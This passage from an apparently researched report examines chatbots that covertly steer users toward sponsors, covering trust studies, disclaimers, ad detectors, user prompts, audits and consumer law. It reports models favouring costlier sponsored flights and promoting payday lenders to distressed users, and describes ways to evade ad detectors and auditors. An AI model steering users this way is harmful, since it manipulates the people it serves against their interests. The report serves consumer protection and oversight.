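People seem to be much less swayed by a model's advice when they are confident in their own first answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the advice changed people's beliefs 89% of the time in an experiment where they began with low confidence, and 44% of the time in one where they began with high confidence. People were as likely to follow a model that had been wrong in the last four trials as one that had been right in all four. Reliance fell to about chance level (21%) only when people were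 very confident in their own answer and had feedback that the model was consistently unhelpful.

Deciding first may therefore protect people least when they most need advice. The participants who discussed Harborview's flood barrier had also decided before talking to the chatbot, and more than half of those who had sided with the experts switched afterwards. Neither result isolates the effect of deciding first, which would require comparing these participants with people who saw the advice straight away.

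Before asking a chatbot about a purchase, users may benefit more from committing to criteria than to an answer. A traveller who first writes down a budget and a neighbourhood can compare the recommended hotel with them. This is a guess, and testing it would require a steered chatbot as well as an honest one.

### General disclaimers

Chatbots often display a warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, in *AI talking science*, tested a somewhat stronger warning on 508 people in Germany in October 2023. All read a chat about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and some first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be worse as a result.

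The warning had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. Excluding the 55% of participants who failed a check on what they had read about the data sources did not change the result. The answers in the chat were correct, so the warning did not measurably reduce trust in good advice, but it is unknown whether it would have made anyone doubt a wrong answer.

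More forceful warnings lower trust. Zhou and colleagues assigned 500 Americans to see either the usual one-line disclaimer or a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad answer about health. Everyone then read the same five ChatGPT answers. Trust averaged 3.13 out of 5 with the disclaimer and 2.73 with the cards, but the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot.

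The cards made people less comfortable using a chatbot, compared with searching the web, for medical questions and for help with an impairment, but did not reliably change their comfort using one for companionship or healthy living. Adjusting trust to the kind of question is part of calibration. But the experiment did not vary the quality of the answers, so it cannot show whether the cards helped people tell good medical advice from bad.

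*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment with 400 people that came closer to testing this. The experiment used logic problems and estimates from images to compare a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some cases, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Some participants became more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to rely on the model.

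Warnings can also change opinions without changing behaviour, as *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found for chatbots that flatter their users.

### Removing humanlike wording

Critics of humanlike design want chatbots to drop "I", warmth and small talk. This change, if it lowered trust at all, would probably lower it for good and bad advice alike, since warmth helped competent and incompetent chatbots about equally in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment. Warmth also doesn't guarantee trust. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) rated a chatbot's answers 5.2 out of 7 for warmth on average, but rated AI chatbots only 3.4 for trust.

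Greussing and colleagues tested a different humanlike feature, the back-and-forth of a chat, in a second experiment with 1,059 people. Participants read the same correct information about sunscreen either as a chat that unfolded on screen, with typing indicators, or as static text under headings. Participants rated the chat as more objective, its source as more trustworthy and its information as more credible, whether the source was a chatbot or a scientist. Replacing the chat with static text would therefore have reduced trust in accurate information.

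In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, a friendly tone seemed to help people trust unwelcome advice. A plain style could remove that help and so favour bad advice. Banning "I" could also weaken warnings about uncertainty, if "I'm not sure" works better than an impersonal phrase.

Unlike designs that target errors, plain design has been studied to some extent in a chatbot with a hidden aim. In the Harborview experiment, the plain chatbot persuaded people at least as well as the warm one.

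### Letting users look for faults

Users could also test a chatbot themselves before relying on it. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 Americans to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair answers. The participants held 551 conversations, mostly on subjects related to their everyday use, and often failed to find the problems they expected. Afterwards they considered the chatbot more trustworthy on average, whether or not they had found a problem. Those who trusted it more at the start were less likely to report problems.

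Finding nothing in a short search for a hidden sponsor should raise trust only a little. Suppose a sponsor influences one topic in twenty, and a user tries two topics at random, which is about as many conversations as each participant had. The user has about a 10% chance of trying a sponsored topic. If they were 80% sure that the assistant was honest, a clean result should make them only 82% sure, even if they would certainly have recognised the steering. Tolsdorf and colleagues studied faults in general, so their experiment doesn't show how well people would search if they knew to look for a sponsor.

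### Software that spots ads

A detector on the user's own device would not need the company's cooperation. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026), Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues trained seven detectors on a public collection of answers from AI search engines. Language models had inserted ads into about a third of these answers.

The researchers then had language models rewrite the ads in four styles to imitate advertisers who want to avoid detection. An ad could be overt or covert and appeal to emotion or reason. A covert ad with a rational appeal might mention a product as one option among several and give a reason for choosing it, such as its price. Ads in this style were the hardest to detect, especially when newer models had written them.

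| Detector | Original ads found | Covert, rational ads from newer models found | Ad-free answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, classifying each word | 99.8% | 98.9% | about 0.2% |
| MiniLM, classifying pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% | about 1% |
| Random forest | 91.4% | 43.0% | about 5% |

The last column follows from the published precision, the share of flagged answers that contained ads. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, needs little computing power and would suit a phone, but it missed more than half of the covert, rational ads.

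False alarms matter most when ads are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 answers contained a covert ad of this kind, the ModernBERT detector would find 99 of the ads and wrongly flag about 20 clean answers. The random forest would find 43 and wrongly flag about 530, so users would soon ignore it or distrust everything.

The best detector tells answers with ads from answers without them far better than people in the book experiment told steered chatbots from honest ones, but its task was easier because each ad was inserted into an otherwise unchanged answer. When a chatbot steers users by leaving out a cheaper flight or describing rival books without enthusiasm, the software has no inserted passage to find. A sponsor could also keep rewriting an ad until the detector missed it. Heineking and colleagues tested only software, so it is unclear whether users would discount a flagged recommendation by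 the right amount.

### Asking for a comparison table

Users can also change what they ask for. *Just Ask for a Table* repeated Wu and colleagues' experiment with expensive sponsored flights. The researchers ran 100 trials on each of twelve models, ten with public weights and two from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o). They then added one of four short requests to the customer's message.

| Request added by the customer | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
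|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The customer's request for a table worked best. GPT-4o never recommended the sponsored flight after that request, but it did so 26% of the time when the operator's system prompt told it to act only in the customer's interest, and 45% of the time with neither.

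However, the request that worked best also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule had almost as large an effect without a table. The experiment did not test a table without the rule, so it is uncertain how much the table itself helped. The rule also suits flights that differ mainly in price. A traveller choosing a hotel may care more about noise or location, and would need to choose the table's columns, because a steered model could leave out one that makes its sponsor look worse.

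The sponsored flight was never the better choice, so the experiment cannot show whether these requests would also filter out good sponsored options. Telling the model to pick the cheapest option would rule out a sponsored hotel that was worth its higher price. Asking only for a table should do less harm, because it gives users more to compare without making any option look suspect. People could ask any assistant for one without suspecting a sponsor. But the flight experiment had no human participants, and most people in the book experiment suspected nothing, so few users may think to ask for a table unless they are taught to.

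The baseline results broadly support Wu and colleagues' findings. GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight in 61% of trials, compared with about 70% implied by the earlier analysis. GPT-4o did so in 45%, well below the earlier 71%, perhaps because OpenAI has changed the model since. All ten open models recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers with high-status jobs, as in the original experiment. In a separate test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the commission again made little difference, but the model recommended the sponsored flight far more often to wealthier customers, in 88% to 93% of trials for those with $200,000 compared with 10% to 15% for those with $500.

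The exact rates depend on how researchers classify the replies. When three models classified the same 1,000 replies from the open models, the share of sponsored recommendations was 47%, 65% and 71%. But by all three classifications, asking for a table reduced the share to less than 2%.

None of these requests addresses the most harmful case, in which a customer in financial distress asks for help and the operator wants to promote payday lenders. In that case, the two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials and the open models in 958 of 1,000. (A keyword search counted any mention, even a negative one, but a manual check of 30 replies suggested that this added less than two percentage points.) The researchers did not test these requests in this setting. A neutral table of payday lenders would help the customer find the cheapest one, but the better advice might be not to borrow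 from any of them.

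## The view that providers, not users, should carry the burden

Labels, warning tags and comparison tables all require users to notice a cue and then discount the advice by the right amount. Some would instead put the burden on the companies that build and run chatbots. If nothing in a conversation distinguishes a sponsored answer from an honest one, even an ideal reasoner can't tell them apart, so the remedy has to change the incentive or the system that serves it.

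If the twenty steered assistants in the earlier example of a hundred became honest, a user who trusted every assistant at 90% would be right about each of them without having to detect steering. If only ten of the twenty reformed, advice would be right 85% of the time on average, and a user who trusted every assistant at that level would have a mean error of 9 points instead of 16. But trust in the ten assistants that were still steered would be 45 points too high, up from 40. Rules that most companies obey therefore make it riskier to trust the others, so the rules need some way to catch offenders.

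### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers, doctors and investment advisers often owe their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the interests of people who depend on their expertise. It includes a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to benefit at a client's expense without the client's consent. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes the same standard for chatbots. The duty would fall on the companies that design and deploy the chatbot, so it would not depend on whether a tool can owe loyalty.

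Under this proposal, a company would first have to recognise a conflict of interest. Erickson's test is whether a reasonable person would consider the chatbot compromised by its ownership, financial interests or political incentives. The company would then have to disclose the conflict, remove it or have the chatbot decline to answer. If a user asked about small-business loans on a platform funded by payday lenders, the chatbot would have to disclose the funding, perhaps at the top of its message. If the conflict could do enough harm, the chatbot could refuse to answer and explain why. The duty also covers conflicts that don't involve a sponsor, so a company could not prolong conversations at the expense of a user's well-being.

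If a notice were enough to satisfy the duty, a company would have little reason to do more, yet most people in the book experiment still chose a sponsored title even when it was labeled. A stricter duty would let a chatbot recommend a sponsor's hotel only if it would have recommended that hotel without the payment.

Telling the model to be loyal would not be enough. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only in the customer's interest, GPT 5.1 mostly recommended the sponsor more. A regulator would therefore have to judge a model's loyalty by its answers. That standard seems achievable, since Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested the lenders in the same researchers' payday-loan test.

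Erickson bases the duty on humanlike design, arguing that a company that presents its chatbot as an understanding adviser takes on an adviser's responsibilities. This is the least convincing part of the proposal. The Harborview experiment showed that plain chatbots can be just as persuasive, and a company could try to escape the duty by removing the small talk. Applying the duty to any chatbot that gives personal advice, whatever its tone, would be safer.

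### Keeping the adviser apart from the seller

A chatbot cannot favour sponsors if it has no information about who they are. A company could therefore have one component write hotel recommendations using only the traveller's request and a list of hotels, with no information about commissions. A second component would then choose an ad to suit the topic and put it in a labelled box. The company would also have to avoid training or selecting the first component based on how much money the ads earned.

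Erickson (2025), in *Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads*, argues that if companies cannot technically distinguish an ad from an ordinary recommendation inside an answer, that may be a reason to keep ads out of answers altogether. Banners and other clearly marked ads could remain.

Such a rule might change little at first. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented product that auctioned places inside generated text (*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, 2026). The rule would matter mainly if companies later came under pressure to sell such places.

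Money can also influence an answer before the model starts to write it. Qiu and Mei give the example of an AI agent that chooses between searching Expedia and Booking.com. If a payment decides that choice, the agent leaves out hotels listed only on the other site, even if it compares the remaining ones fairly. By contrast, a search engine that demotes a competitor still includes it in the results.

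Outsiders can also influence a chatbot's advice by changing the content it draws on. In one experiment that Qiu and Mei review, manipulated web pages made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera. Even a company with no advertisers would need to guard against this.

The separation should also protect sponsored products from unfair treatment. Qiu and Mei cite evidence that AI shopping agents penalise products labelled "Sponsored", which would put a sponsor's hotel at a disadvantage even when it was the best choice. An adviser that could not see the label would judge the hotel on its merits.

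### Auditing answers with and without the sponsor

An outside auditor could read a chatbot's system prompt, its sponsors' contracts and the goals used in training. These would show what the company intended, but not how much the chatbot's answers changed. To measure that, Qiu and Mei compare the system with a version that has no commercial arrangement:

influence = P(product recommended, with the arrangement) − P(product recommended, without it)

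Both probabilities are for the same user and the same question. The auditor would remove the sponsor's instructions from a copy of the system, change nothing else, and ask both versions each question many times, because a model's answers vary.

Suppose a hotel appears in 20% of answers without its sponsorship and 30% with it. An auditor would need about 290 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 answers from each version. No traveller could run this test, but the audit of ChatGPT's ads by Friedler and colleagues involved more than 127,000 conversations.

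The auditor would also need to test different kinds of users, since models in Wu and colleagues' experiments steered wealthier and poorer customers differently. Testing ten kinds of users on fifty topics, with 290 answers from each of the two versions, would take 290,000 answers. Even if the company were honest, those 500 comparisons would produce about 25 false alarms at the usual 5% threshold, so the auditor would have to repeat any comparison that raised an alarm.

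Counting product names would miss some of the influence. Qiu and Mei imagine a dominant treadmill manufacturer that pays a chatbot to advise people to buy a good treadmill. Suppose everyone follows the advice and half of buyers choose the leading brand. If payment raises the share of fitness answers that suggest a treadmill from 20% to 40%, the share of users who buy that brand doubles from 10% to 20%, although no answer mentions it. An audit would have to compare the kinds of solution each version suggests, its caveats and the alternatives it omits. Qiu and Mei note that existing measures of answer quality detect distorted facts better than missing options.

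The comparison also requires a version without the sponsor. An auditor can easily delete a sponsor's instruction from a system prompt, but can't do this if the company trained the model to favour the sponsor. An earlier version of the model may be a poor baseline because it might differ in many other ways. Even with a good baseline, a dishonest company could switch off the steering for accounts it recognised as the auditor's, so auditors should run some tests from accounts that look like those of ordinary customers. Qiu and Mei offer a framework but have not tried it on a commercial chatbot.

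### What existing law reaches

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, sets the main rules in the United States. Its guidance on native advertising, which imitates the content around it, treats an ad as deceptive if it appears to be impartial advice or hides that it comes from an advertiser (FTC, 2015). A paid recommendation that a chatbot presents as its own judgment seems to fit this description well.

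An ad's format is deceptive under the FTC's policy only if it materially misleads consumers about the ad's commercial nature, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Enforcement Policy Statement Addressing “Native” Advertising and Deceptively Formatted Advertisements*. The National Law Review reports that the policy also applies to everyone who helps create or present native ads, so a chatbot's operator could be responsible as well as the advertiser. But the policy assumes an identifiable ad, and it is hard to identify which words are the ad when a sponsor pays for faint praise of its rivals.

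The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans paid promotion in editorial content unless the payment is clear to consumers. A 2019 amendment also banned undisclosed payment for a higher place in search results. The amended directive defines ranking as the prominence given to products, whatever technology presents them, which could cover a chatbot's list of hotels. The directive also treats omitting important information as misleading if the omission is likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy.

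The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to identify each ad and who paid for it. But it defines a platform as a service that stores its users' information and spreads it to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't clearly fit that definition. The EU AI Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's decisions, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Under its preamble, lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself. Steering a user to a payday loan might meet the threshold for harm, but steering one to a slightly worse hotel almost certainly would not.

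### Laws and bills of 2026

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 US states. A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), is the proposal most relevant to hidden sponsors. Representative Seth Magaziner introduced it on 25 August, and it would cover chatbots and AI search summaries whose operators have more than 50,000 monthly users.

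These operators would have to disclose a commercial arrangement that influences an answer, including by ranking or omitting brands in general advice. They would also have to disclose when a third party supplied or funded the system prompt, retrieved sources or training data under such an arrangement. The notice would have to identify the relationship and appear with or before the content. Operators could not instruct a chatbot to deny a commercial relationship when a user asked directly, and would have to keep a current internal register of arrangements. People harmed by a violation could sue for their losses or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

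The bill's treatment of omissions is unusually well suited to chatbots. But the bill would not ban paid influence, and it would not require operators to publish the register or let outsiders audit it. It may also require too many notices. If a company pays a newspaper for access to its archive, the payment influences the chatbot's answers, so every answer drawn from the archive might need a notice. That many notices could make people distrust good advice as well as bad.

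Magaziner slightly overstates the case for his bill. *Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (Office of Rep. Seth Magaziner, 2026) cites a study in which almost all models favoured sponsored flights over cheaper ones. The study is apparently by Wu and colleagues, who found that 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time, after the researchers had asked them to promote sponsors.

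The table applies these rules to a hotel chatbot. It is a reading of their wording, and courts could decide differently.

| Rule | Unlabelled recommendation of a sponsor | Paid caveats about rivals, or their omission | Favouring the operator's own hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC policy | Covered if materially misleading | Possibly covered, but hard to prove | Unclear |
| EU unfair practices directive | Covered | Covered if likely to change a purchase | Covered if the commercial aim is not apparent |
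| EU AI Act | Only with manipulation and significant harm | Only with manipulation and significant harm | Only with manipulation and significant harm |
| House bill | Covered | Covered | Probably not covered, as nobody has paid |

States have moved faster for children and patients. California's *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026), which the governor approved on 10 September, applies to companion chatbots, meaning chatbots that can sustain a relationship with the user. From July 2027, operators may not use personal information from a child's chats to target ads. They may show ads related to the current session, but must label them.

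The California law also addresses the incentive to prolong conversations. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from flattering children excessively or discouraging them from taking breaks, and they must submit to independent audits. But the duty to prevent improper advertising in a chat does not cover recommendations the user explicitly requests, which is when a child is most likely to want advice about what to buy. A stricter earlier version would have required operators to prevent product ads during children's chats, according to a July analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026).

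The law's definition of a companion chatbot excludes customer service chatbots, so it would not cover a typical hotel-booking assistant. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) describes another new state law, AB 1609, that covers customer service chatbots at large businesses. It requires these businesses to disclose that the customer is talking to a chatbot and to offer a human agent, but the customer would still not know which hotel pays the most commission.

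Utah requires mental health chatbots to identify ads and disclose any sponsorship (Counsel Stack, *Utah § 13-72a-202*, 2026). According to the National Law Review, suppliers also may not use what a person types to choose which product to advertise. That ban removes some of the incentive to exploit a user's confession of loneliness or debt, even if the user overlooks the ad label. The U.S. Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) would ban using minors' data for targeted ads, but would not cover adults' chats.

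### Ads pay for free access

The best argument against strict rules is that advertising gives people a useful assistant for free. People who cannot afford a subscription would lose it, and Robertson's coin experiment suggested that biased advice can be better than none. Commercial influence can also help users directly. Qiu and Mei point out that people with limited time may benefit when a system points them to a relevant product.

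However, most of the proposals would allow labelled ads, which already earn ChatGPT some money, though less than a dollar a year per weekly user. Companies might earn much more by selling influence over answers, since persuasion more than doubled the share of sponsored choices in the book experiment. Banning such sales could therefore make the free service more limited.

But users may pay for this kind of free service through worse purchases. In Wu and colleagues' flight test, the sponsored ticket cost at least $501 more than the alternative. That difference would cover more than five years of ChatGPT's $8-a-month plan. People who buy on a chatbot's advice would subsidise those who don't.

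Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) suggests another way to fund chatbots, in which public agencies build AI models and offer them to everyone. According to the essay, it is uncertain whether AI companies can sustain themselves on subscriptions. Public funding would remove the advertiser, although a government may have its own reasons to influence what people believe.

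### Loyalty when interests are unclear

Erickson accepts that a user's "best interest" can be hard to define and may vary between cultures. For example, a user who asks for the best vape wants a recommendation, but a chatbot that prioritizes their health might refuse to give one. Erickson thinks the chatbot should provide the information and warn about the risks, acting as an adviser rather than a moral authority, and refuse only in serious cases.

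For hidden sponsors, a narrower duty avoids much of this difficulty. An auditor can use the no-sponsor comparison to test one part of loyalty, whether a payment changed a hotel recommendation, without deciding which hotel is best for the traveller. The duty would not guarantee good advice, because a chatbot without sponsors can still flatter people or lack information about hotels. It also doesn't settle what the chatbot should do when someone in debt asks for the fastest possible loan and the lender's product is exactly what they requested.

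### Proving influence in a single answer

Even a successful audit may not help an individual customer. If sponsorship raises a hotel's rate of recommendation from 20% to 30%, only a third of the recommendations are due to the sponsorship, assuming the payment never makes the hotel less likely to appear. If a guest sued over one of them, there would be a two-in-three chance that the chatbot would have recommended the hotel anyway.

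Regulators can avoid this problem by acting on the pattern across thousands of answers. A law can also base the provider's duty on what goes into the system. The House bill requires disclosure of a system prompt that a third party has supplied or funded, whether or not anyone can find its effect in a particular sentence. This makes violations easier to prove, but it also means the bill could require notices on answers that no sponsor has distorted.

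### Rules that favour large companies

Audits and legal advice cost a start-up a larger share of its income than they cost OpenAI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records this objection to SB 1119 from the American Innovators Network in its analysis of the bill. A coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce also complained that the duties were too prescriptive and burdensome. According to the same analysis, OpenAI had earlier joined the advocacy group Common Sense Media in proposing a comprehensive ballot measure on chatbots, which they later dropped. A large company can operate under rules that a small one cannot, though OpenAI's involvement doesn't prove that it wanted to burden competitors.

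Erickson replies that law firms and medical offices already operate under similar duties. That shows the duties are workable, but legal and medical advice is expensive. Legislators can instead exempt small operators, as the House bill does for those with fewer than 50,000 monthly users and AB 1609 does for businesses with revenue of $500 million or less. But a small travel site can rent a powerful model and write its own sales instructions, so its customers may need as much protection as ChatGPT's users.

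The cost depends on which duty the law imposes. A ban on taking money to alter recommendations costs an honest start-up almost nothing, because it has no sponsors to record and no conflicts to disclose. Regular outside audits cost much more. Legislators could reserve them for large operators and for smaller ones that accept commissions or have been the subject of credible complaints to regulators.
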